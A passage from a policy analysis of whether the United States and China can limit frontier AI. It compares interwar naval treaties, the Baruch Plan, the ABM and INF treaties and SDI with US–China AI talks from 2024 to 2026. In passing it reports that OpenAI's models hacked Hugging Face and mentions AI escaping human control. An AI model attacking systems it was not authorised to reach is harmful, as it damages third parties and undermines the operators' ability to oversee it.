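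The bargaining example supports her on forecasts. In the earlier case with no possible deal, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. If both come to believe that a race has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the good, A's minimum falls from 0.79 to 0.71 and B's maximum rises from 0.70 to 0.74. A deal becomes possible although they still disagree about the value of the good and about who would win it. If only one of them believes in the danger, there is still no deal. If only A does, its minimum of 0.71 is just above B's maximum of 0.70. If only B does, A's minimum of 0.79 is above B's maximum of 0.74.

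Kreps's case for speed is weaker. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that fierce competition makes companies cut corners on safety. Progress is also less visible than Kreps assumes, because the leading laboratories have unreleased models, and eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the American military's classified networks. She concedes that a state that shares information may lose out to one that does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Visible progress could also persuade a sceptical state that the prize is real, which would improve its forecast but could make it want to race. Kreps also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, which would leave far more time to build shared forecasts than many developers now expect there to be.

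### Talking less about winning

Mueller would start with what governments say, and he advises a leading country not to oversell the military power of AGI to a rival that is already nervous. In the bargaining model, the leading country would also accept a smaller share if it became less certain of victory and expected to gain less from it.

He admits that Washington has little influence in this compared with companies that want investment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná argues that such talk can be self-fulfilling, because if each side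 assumes that restraint only lets the other move ahead, both will accelerate.

Following Mueller's advice could make it harder to warn of catastrophe, since the most alarming claims about AI's dangers also imply that it is very powerful. A government could try to avoid this problem by playing down what a winner could do to its rival and emphasising accidents that would harm both. Even then, Mueller expects reputations to change slowly and foreign audiences to trust actions over words, so modest statements from officials will not make a country seem harmless while it spends trillions of dollars on data centres.

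### Unofficial talks about words

Experts without government posts can discuss these subjects more freely. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such talks since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

A glossary can remove disagreements that are only about words, such as those over "loss of control" and the Chinese term for AGI. An American who misreads either term may wrongly infer a secret programme or a shared fear. Agreed definitions would also help negotiators specify what a cap covers.

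Two governments can define superintelligence in the same way and still disagree about whether anyone will build it soon. Xiao reports that many experts on both sides share similar worries about where AI is heading, but people who attend 14 rounds of talks are probably more worried, and more willing to cooperate, than the officials they advise. They also usually don't know their governments' secrets, so they can do little about disagreements that come from private information.

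Exercises may be more useful to experts than a glossary, because running the same scenario separately and comparing the results would show where Chinese and American assumptions differ. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies.

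Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists that any such exchange be reciprocal. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States had written alone. A definition or test that Chinese experts helped write would avoid this objection, even if it closely resembled the American version.

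## Four twentieth-century negotiations over arms the parties valued differently

Four twentieth-century negotiations offer a rough test of whether states must agree on what a weapon is worth before they can limit it. If they must, negotiations should have failed wherever the parties disagreed about its worth. In each case, though, something other than the weapon's value might also explain the result.

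### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the wars

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, and a second naval treaty followed in London in 1930. The treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and Coe and Vaynman find that they held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

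Naval staffs largely agreed on the value of a battleship, which they generally treated as the main measure of sea power, but they needed sea power in different places. The United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of battleship for every ten of their own. The United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, so an American fleet sent against Japan would have had no strong base nearby. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, cites this as a treaty that gave each side a different advantage, with the larger fleet going to the United States and the upper hand in Northeast Asia going to Japan.

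Governments could check the naval limits without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and they could learn about it from spies and newspapers. The British Admiralty thought small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed but large ones would not.

Armies and air forces were much harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and British officials remarked that Germany had potential soldiers as long as it had men of military age. A factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military industry began.

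Inspection could have settled much of this. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France believed the supervision worked. France wanted inspection in any new deal because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weak. But Britain refused inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had run down, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

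Britain wanted to hide this weakness even from its friends. It had guaranteed France against German attack in the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing in the guarantee if they saw how weak Britain was. American officials worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the Philippines' defences.

Britain and France disagreed more about the value of inspecting tanks and bombers than about the value of the weapons themselves. How easily each weapon could be monitored explains the results better than how differently the governments valued it, because the same governments, with the same rivalries, reached agreement on ships but not on aircraft.

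Coe and Vaynman mention an option the powers did not take, which was to ban the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspectors, because they would not have had to tell an army truck from a farmer's. But every economy would have lost the use of motor vehicles. A strict cap on all AI chips would be a milder version of the same trade-off.

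The naval limits ended when some parties changed what they wanted. Germany and Japan abandoned the limits after political upheavals at home, and Maurer adds that both had already cheated on their arms control commitments.

### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs, and it would license and inspect safer work. This would make cheating easier to spot, because a country would break the rules just by having a plant of the forbidden kind. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

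Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later and proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Arrangements for control would follow, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each plan's sequence left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet uranium and industry while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their monopoly and gained a list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

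The two governments seemed to disagree about what the bomb was worth. The United States had just used it to help end a war, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. Stalin told a journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. Yet in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he had set up a crash programme to build one and put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. The scarce resources he committed to it suggest that the two governments differed very little over the bomb's value, even though his public words implied a wide difference.

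At the end of 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

There are competing explanations for the failure. Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the terms. The dispute over sequence could have prevented a deal even between governments that sincerely wanted one, because neither could trust the other to complete the second step. Soviet secrecy was a further obstacle. Coe and Vaynman find that both superpowers saw the danger of inspection from the start of the Cold War. In a 1951 report, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American information, although it thought only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. In 1959, Soviet diplomats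 at the United Nations likewise described inspections as necessary but harmful to security.

None of these explanations depends on the two states disagreeing about the weapon's value. The Baruch Plan is better evidence that two states can both value a weapon very highly and still fail to agree, as we would expect from the bargaining arithmetic.

### Missile defence from London to Glassboro

By the end of 1966, the Soviet Union had begun to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, designed to shoot down incoming warheads. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson, listed this among the events forcing a decision on an American system. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, opposed a large one, arguing that an enemy could offset it by adding offensive missiles, which cost less than the interceptors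 needed to stop them.

Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, objected to this reasoning in London in February 1967. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he told Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, that he was astonished by a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that a country that built defences without adding to its offensive weapons was concerned with defence, and that nuclear war would lose its meaning if every country could perfect such systems. He also predicted that money saved on defence would go into offensive weapons.

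He was less committed to missile defence than this sounds. In the same conversation he acknowledged that one side's defences could lead the other to strengthen its offence. He said that the Soviet Union had not made a final decision, that ABM systems were very costly and that he did not want to develop them. The Americans learned this from the British, and a senior State Department official passed it to the White House, calling it the "best and deepest insight" they had into Soviet leaders' views on the subject.

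Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin in person that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary probably written in 1968, records that Johnson repeatedly asked for a time and place for further talks. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He was still shocked by McNamara's speech about costs, which he regarded as a "commercial approach" to the problem.

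Part of the quarrel may have been a misunderstanding. McNamara told Kosygin on 23 June that he wanted to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, and Johnson repeated this in the afternoon. Two days later Kosygin again objected that the Americans wanted to discuss only defence. He may have misunderstood them, or he may have used the objection as an excuse to wait. He also thought the two governments should deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 June, he asked how the United States could cut military spending while the war in Vietnam alone was costing it more than $20 billion.

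So the two sides failed to agree in 1967, and their real difference over the value of missile defence was only one of several obstacles. Within three years the Soviet position had changed. Formal talks began in November 1969, and in April 1970 American negotiators proposed to limit each side to one or two ABM bases. The Soviet negotiators accepted the idea in principle at once.

One possible reason is that Soviet leaders came round to McNamara's view that defences drive an arms race. Podvig (2013), a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, writes that by 1983 most specialists in both countries held similar views of how offence and defence interact. Another possible reason is that Soviet leaders feared losing a technological race. Coe and Vaynman emphasise a third change, in monitoring. They argue that the later talks succeeded, where talks on Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze strategic weapons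 had failed, because satellites had become good enough to check the limits without inspectors. But better satellites cannot explain why Kosygin had defended missile defence on principle.

### One treaty for people who wanted different things

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It let each country keep two ABM bases, a limit later reduced to one. Maurer uses the treaty to argue that arms control can serve people with incompatible aims. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a theory of why wars start.

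| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a treaty should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups that profit from arms and promote conflict | Reduce weapons and weaken those groups |
| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Limit those weapons and protect deterrence |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Hold those states back and keep peaceful ones stronger |

Supporters of stability in the Nixon administration included the secretary of state, William Rogers, and the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith. They thought missile defence was inherently dangerous and wanted to ban it. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, disagreed. They believed American strength in electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better system than anything the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard as a start.

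In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that the United States would not get 12 sites soon. A treaty would at least limit the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress would fund, so they began to support the strict limits that their opponents wanted for other reasons.

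The Americans still hoped for an edge. When Congress seemed likely to fund more sites, the Pentagon asked for four American bases to one Soviet base. The negotiators later lowered the request to two to one. By then the Pentagon was interested in another plan, to place thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos and leave the Soviet Union with its single site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, judged that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. Kissinger had mixed aims. In 1969 he told Nixon that a treaty could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

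The final text satisfied both camps because they cared about different periods. Those who wanted stability got firm limits immediately and expected them to be permanent. Those who wanted advantage got the right to keep a base, continue research and test some components, although allowing such tests made Soviet cheating harder to detect. They also got a clause that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. This camp saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready.

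Maurer's claim that the treaty served all three purposes at once fits the treaty's whole history better than it fits 1972. The treaty began as a compromise between stability and advantage. Supporters of disarmament had come to support it by the 1980s, because they thought states without defences could safely make deep cuts in their missiles. By the late 1990s, advocates of advantage believed missile defence technology was ready. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

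This is good evidence that people can support the same limit while expecting the technology to develop in opposite ways. But most of it concerns factions in Washington that served one president and, unlike a foreign government, could not veto the treaty. Maurer describes the evidence about Soviet motives as limited and mixed. The analogy with two rival governments is therefore plausible, but his documents do not prove it.

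### Reykjavik and a shield nobody had built

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly from space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". American officials now praised missile defence, and Soviet officials condemned it. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2024) describes this as a complete reversal of their positions in the 1960s. Each government viewed missile defence more favourably when it expected to lead in it, so their stated theories may have depended partly on who was ahead.

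Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to a major arms agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the Soviet record, published in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan proposed to halve strategic weapons in five years and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles in ten. Neither side would leave the ABM Treaty during those ten years, but afterwards either could deploy missile defences. Within minutes the two men were discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

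They failed to agree on where the United States could test SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for the ten years. Reagan had deliberately left the word "laboratory" out of his text, and he argued that the ABM Treaty allowed some tests outside them. Gorbachev said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan gave way. Reagan asked him not to turn down a historic opportunity over "one word", and Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle.

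Reagan described the shield as a "gas mask" that would protect people if someone rebuilt missiles after the powers had destroyed them. He did not claim to know it would work, and said future leaders might find it too costly. Gorbachev was not convinced and said he had heard about gas masks "probably ten times already." Both also worried about their reputations at home. Reagan said his critics would accuse him of breaking a promise, and Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Soviet leaders also feared that successful tests could lead to offensive weapons in space.

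Soviet leaders gave up a lot to stop a system that their own experts doubted. Podvig, who studied internal Soviet documents, reports that a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had found even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons unlikely before about 2000. Other studies also reached sceptical conclusions.

An example with invented numbers helps explain the Soviet position. Suppose a shield can stop 500 warheads. Against 10,000 it is nearly useless, because 9,500 get through, but once both sides have cut their forces to 500, it stops them all. A disarmament treaty can therefore make a poor defence very valuable. If both sides agree to eliminate their missiles but each secretly keeps a few, the country with a shield is also safer. Podvig concludes that Moscow insisted on limits to defence mainly because it believed deep cuts were impossible without them, not because it specifically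 feared SDI.

Soviet politics pushed in the same direction. The defence industry was enthusiastic about SDI because it could ask for money for matching programmes. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, in which the industry bundled new projects with many already under way. The sceptical studies did not stop this, and officials who worried that missile defences would be destabilising had little influence on what the industry developed.

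The two leaders had agreed to respect the ABM Treaty for ten years, but their dispute over valuation also became a dispute over what the treaty prohibited. The Reagan administration favoured a broad reading, which allowed tests of defences based on new technology, and the Soviet government insisted on a narrow one. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, credits the US Senate with eventually defeating the broad reading, mainly because senators did not want presidents to reinterpret treaties without them. The Soviet Union thus got some of what it had wanted at Reykjavik without making a concession in return.

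Nazarkin calls missile defence the main reason the summit failed. Podvig suggests that part of the Soviet offer may have been propaganda that the Soviet military had not approved. If so, a concession on laboratories might only have revealed other objections. An agreement to eliminate every nuclear weapon would also have raised verification problems that the two leaders barely discussed in their final session.

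### How the two sides reached the INF Treaty

Four months later, on 28 February 1987, Gorbachev offered to settle the dispute over intermediate-range missiles without waiting for a deal on SDI or strategic weapons. He and Reagan still disagreed about the value of a space shield when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. The treaty eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

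Soviet experts had meanwhile found a cheaper response. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting plans went to the leadership in July 1987 and included missiles that burned their fuel more quickly, decoys, warheads that could manoeuvre, and weapons to attack satellites. Most of these measures relied on proven technology and cost relatively little. In the earlier example, if each of the 500 warheads travels with nine decoys that the shield cannot distinguish from warheads, the shield's 500 shots will hit about 50 warheads, and 450 will get through.

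Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue reductions. In September 1987 they stopped linking progress on strategic weapons to the ABM Treaty. They never carried out most of the planned countermeasures, which were insurance in case talks failed or the United States left the treaty.

The finished plans came too late to explain Gorbachev's offer in February, although scepticism about SDI was already spreading. That month the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from exile, compared a space shield to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. Arms control had also begun to affect the Soviet Union's own space weapons. The same month, officials cancelled most of the work planned for Skif-DM, a large spacecraft connected with an anti-satellite laser, because the experiments could look like weapons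 tests. The spacecraft, the last of its kind, flew in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error.

The main rival explanation for the INF Treaty is inspection. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere inspections" of missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing. In 1986 they began to look at more limited inspections, and they later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

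Soviet leaders also changed their minds about secrecy. Coe and Vaynman report that the leaders came to see their military's resistance to inspectors as an attempt to hide waste and incompetence more than real secrets. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that the leaders had earlier feared that openness to the West would make Soviet citizens doubt the system. The shift came in the mid-1980s, while relations with Washington were still tense.

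Doubts about the other side's intentions lasted almost until the end. Vaynman describes how Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987 and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification the treaty needed. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity meant for American policy.

Safer inspections were probably necessary for the INF Treaty, but they would not have been enough if Gorbachev had kept insisting on a deal about SDI first.

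### How far SDI resembles frontier AI

SDI is the closest of these cases to a dispute over superintelligence because nobody had built the shield. The other negotiations concerned existing weapons, or at least defences that one side had begun to deploy. At Reykjavik, each leader had to judge a technology from forecasts that varied within each country, and companies and government departments had money at stake in those forecasts. The argument narrowed to where to draw the line between laboratory research and tests outside the laboratory, much as an AI treaty might depend on what counts as a training run.

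Soviet experts never came to share Reagan's hopes for SDI. The talks moved forward as Soviet leaders became more confident that they could tolerate the programme. The disagreement about its value probably helped, because the sceptical side stopped demanding concessions on a programme it no longer feared much. If Soviet scientists had concluded that Reagan was right, Gorbachev would have had a stronger reason to refuse a deal.

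A sceptical Chinese government might not be able to follow his example. Decoys and faster missiles were a cheap way to counter a missile shield, and Soviet engineers knew how to build them. Fearon's argument, described earlier, suggests that similar measures could protect a nuclear arsenal from an enemy with advanced AI. But they would not help against AI-assisted hacking, a lasting economic lead or a system that escaped human control.

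SDI also differed from frontier AI in having only one customer, and delaying it would not have hurt consumers. Frontier models already have paying users, so limiting them would hurt people outside the armed forces. Tests in space are easier for foreigners to observe than computing inside a data centre. Reagan could offer to wait ten years because he did not expect to deploy a shield sooner, but many AI developers would regard ten years as far too long to promise.

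Separating the issues may also be harder with AI. Intermediate-range missiles were physical objects that the two sides could count and destroy, whatever happened to SDI. Washington and Beijing could likewise sign a narrow agreement, for instance on AI in nuclear command. That might be worth having, but it would not limit the development of more capable models, just as the INF Treaty did not limit SDI.

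Gorbachev was also lucky, or well advised, to set SDI aside. The programme did not produce a working shield, and in January 1991 the United States reoriented it towards stopping small or accidental attacks. A government that set frontier AI aside in the same way would be taking the risk that AI sceptics are wrong.

When the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on strategic weapons in 1991, it protected itself by declaring that the treaty could last only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty. A sceptical party to an AI agreement could make a similar declaration, which would give it a stated reason to leave if the other side's frontier programme turned out to matter.

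### Whether opposed aims rule out arms control

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, is much more pessimistic in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to replace it, and that these opposing objectives "make meaningful arms control impossible". He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States has no use for arms treaties with Britain or France, he writes, and cannot get good ones from its enemies. He supports continued talks but expects them to reveal more disagreements than they resolve.

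Trachtenberg uses the ABM Treaty as his main example. American officials thought both sides had accepted mutual vulnerability, so Moscow would have less reason to build offensive missiles. In June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that the treaty would reduce "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Trachtenberg replies that the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. He thinks Moscow signed to stop American progress in a field where the Soviets were behind.

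Maurer's evidence weakens this argument, because Laird and Packard had the same kind of motive. They wanted to hold Soviet defences back until the United States could build better ones. The treaty still kept both countries from building nationwide missile defences for almost thirty years, so seeking advantage does not necessarily make a treaty meaningless.

However, Maurer does not completely refute Trachtenberg, who judges a treaty by whether it improves American security, not by whether enemies can sign one. The Soviet build-up is a fair objection to what Kissinger promised Congress, but it does not prove that the United States would have been safer without the treaty, because the Soviet Union might have built even more missiles to overcome an American defence.

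Trachtenberg also points to Soviet and Russian cheating, which did occur. The Soviet Union, for example, built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. But Egel and Vaynman note that the violation did not end that treaty or prevent the INF Treaty, and that Moscow dealt with it only in 1989. Gray's rule also has exceptions, since the interwar naval treaties limited the American and British fleets as well as Japan's.

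Trachtenberg's argument is strongest where an agreement would have to settle the wider rivalry. Moscow and Washington could sign a treaty on missile defence without agreeing about the future of Europe or communism. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) accepts that China, Russia and the United States disagree profoundly about the purposes of arms control, but still proposes nine limited measures. Some would help every party, while others would address one country's concerns and need to be part of a package. A broad halt to frontier AI would come closer to Trachtenberg's case, because both governments might believe it would decide which of them led the world.

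### What four cases can show

| Negotiation | What the sides thought the weapon was worth | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits between the wars | Similar views of battleships; Britain and France divided over inspection | Naval treaties; no limits on armies or aircraft | Ships were easier to monitor |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High for both, though Stalin denied it | No deal | Neither side would take the first risk |
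| Missile defence, 1967–72 | Kosygin defended it; McNamara thought it wasteful; Laird saw an American edge | No deal in 1967; treaty in 1972 | Vietnam in 1967; better satellites by 1972 |
| SDI and INF, 1986–87 | Reagan hoped for safety; Soviet experts doubted it would work but feared it alongside deep cuts | No deal in 1986; treaty in 1987 | Safer inspections and changes in Soviet politics |

The INF and ABM treaties make it hard to maintain that everyone must agree on what a technology is worth before states can agree on anything. The INF Treaty comes close to being a clear counterexample, since the American and Soviet governments signed it while they still disagreed about SDI, but it did not limit SDI itself. The ABM Treaty did limit missile defenses, which some of its American supporters expected to be worthless and others expected to be decisive.

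We cannot learn from these cases how much a disagreement reduces the chance of a deal. If 40 per cent of negotiations succeeded when the parties valued a weapon similarly and 20 per cent when they did not, a researcher would need about 80 negotiations of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even this large a difference by the usual statistical standards. The table has only four, and they are not independent. Three involve the same two countries, and the argument at Reykjavik was partly about the treaty of 1972. They may not be typical either, because historians remember them for being important or dramatic.

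A larger sample would be difficult to assemble. Vaynman's catalogue of agreements leaves out the negotiations that failed, so a researcher would have to find those and then work out what each government privately believed a weapon was worth. Stalin's 1946 remarks show how misleading the public record can be.

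## United States–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in May 2024. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI, and that they would open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit the development of AI, and neither president is known to have asked for such a limit.

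### Geneva, May 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side published its own account. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no joint statement, joint project or new rules in the public record.

According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the American delegation concentrated on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the two sides had not seriously discussed the dangers of frontier models. A few months later the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

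Different theories of AI's value could explain the result of the talks. A government that sees AI mainly as a tool for industry would care more about its supply of chips than about superhuman systems. But a government secretly racing to AGI would have complained about chip controls at least as loudly, so the complaint is weak evidence of what China believes. China's choice of delegates is slightly better evidence, because a government alarmed by frontier AI would probably have sent people who understood it. A foreign ministry that expected accusations would also have sent diplomats, though. The chip controls themselves are a simpler explanation, since China wanted them loosened and the Biden administration was still adding to them in January 2025.

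### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They did so at their last meeting before Biden left office, according to a Politico report cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the agreement.

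The two leaders could make this statement without agreeing about the value of AI. Even a government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage does not want software to start a nuclear war by mistake. Each government also has reason to keep its own weapons under human control even if the other does not, so neither had to inspect the other first. A cap on frontier training is different, because each side would want to keep to it only if the other did.

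The statement was easy to make partly because it was vague. For example, an officer with two minutes to approve a launch plan written by software has only formal control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In May 2026 he proposed that the two countries agree on specific red lines and detailed ways to assess and control the risks, and that they bring in Britain, France and Russia.

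Official talks about AI safety then stopped for more than a year. Donald Trump's new administration showed little interest in them, and its AI discussions with Beijing mostly concerned chips. Domestic politics is the best explanation for the pause, but the administration's view of AI's value may also have contributed. It measured success by market share, so it had less reason than the previous administration to discuss the dangers of frontier models.

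### How Mythos changed the agenda

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and quickly write working attacks on them. Only Anthropic's researchers, a few partners and vetted security experts could use it, because most of the flaws it had found still had no public fix. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI at their coming summit, including safety and threats from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

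Geopolitechs suggests three reasons why Mythos would lead Washington to seek Chinese cooperation. If the American government reviewed powerful models before their release, American companies would slow down and Chinese companies would catch up, unless Beijing required similar reviews. If American companies withheld a dangerous model and a Chinese company released an equivalent, criminals would use the Chinese one. Washington might also want both countries to promise not to use frontier models for cyberwarfare, biological weapons research or attacks on civilian infrastructure.

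These reasons depend on how far behind China is. Amodei estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months behind Mythos, and an American government evaluation reportedly found DeepSeek's V4 model to be about eight months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese company published an equivalent model eight months after Mythos, defenders would have only that long to fix the flaws it could find.

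Both governments can worry about hacking without believing that AI will give one country a decisive advantage. A country that puts AI in every factory and hospital has more connected systems for hackers to attack. Just before the summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing.

Later incidents also raised concerns about accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had warned in May that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a risk that exists however much or little the United States or China thinks AI is worth.

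The attack on Hugging Face led people to different policy conclusions. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. He concluded that the bigger danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who also addressed the council, wanted faster sharing of information about incidents, and Amodei also wanted governments to verify each other's commitments.

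Geopolitechs compares Mythos to earlier shocks that pushed governments into cooperation, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Chernobyl accident. Chernobyl is the better comparison so far, because it led governments to set up a system for reporting nuclear accidents rather than to stop building reactors.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. AI was a minor subject in public, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned the competition over technology in its account. The two leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI, but their governments described its purpose differently.

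US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation" of powerful models to non-state actors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Unlike Bessent, the spokesperson named no danger and put development first.

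Different theories of AI value explain this step better than any other. A rule against the proliferation of powerful models would restrict the open releases that help China spread AI through its economy, but it would do less harm to American companies that sell access to closed models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned at the time that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

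Each description of the talks was also useful in bargaining over chip controls. If the talks were about development, Chinese officials could present the controls as an obstacle to it, while American officials could call the controls irrelevant if the talks were about terrorists and criminals.

Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue despite their disagreement over Taiwan. In a closed-door meeting during the visit, Xi told Trump that this disagreement could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026).

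Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but that took about four months. Meanwhile, Americans discussed what to ask for. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical methods that would require no negotiation. It would cover cyber threats, the use of AI to help with weapons, and unreliable AI systems, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts, because they thought the lack of a good mix of the two had stalled the Geneva meeting.

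Former American officials supported the talks for a different reason, arguing that Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may have helped win support for the talks in Washington, but it would have confirmed some Chinese experts' existing fear that joint safety tests would become a way to spy on Chinese companies.

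### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, for the first session a few days before Xi's state visit in late September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The ministry announced several areas of agreement on trade but no result on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

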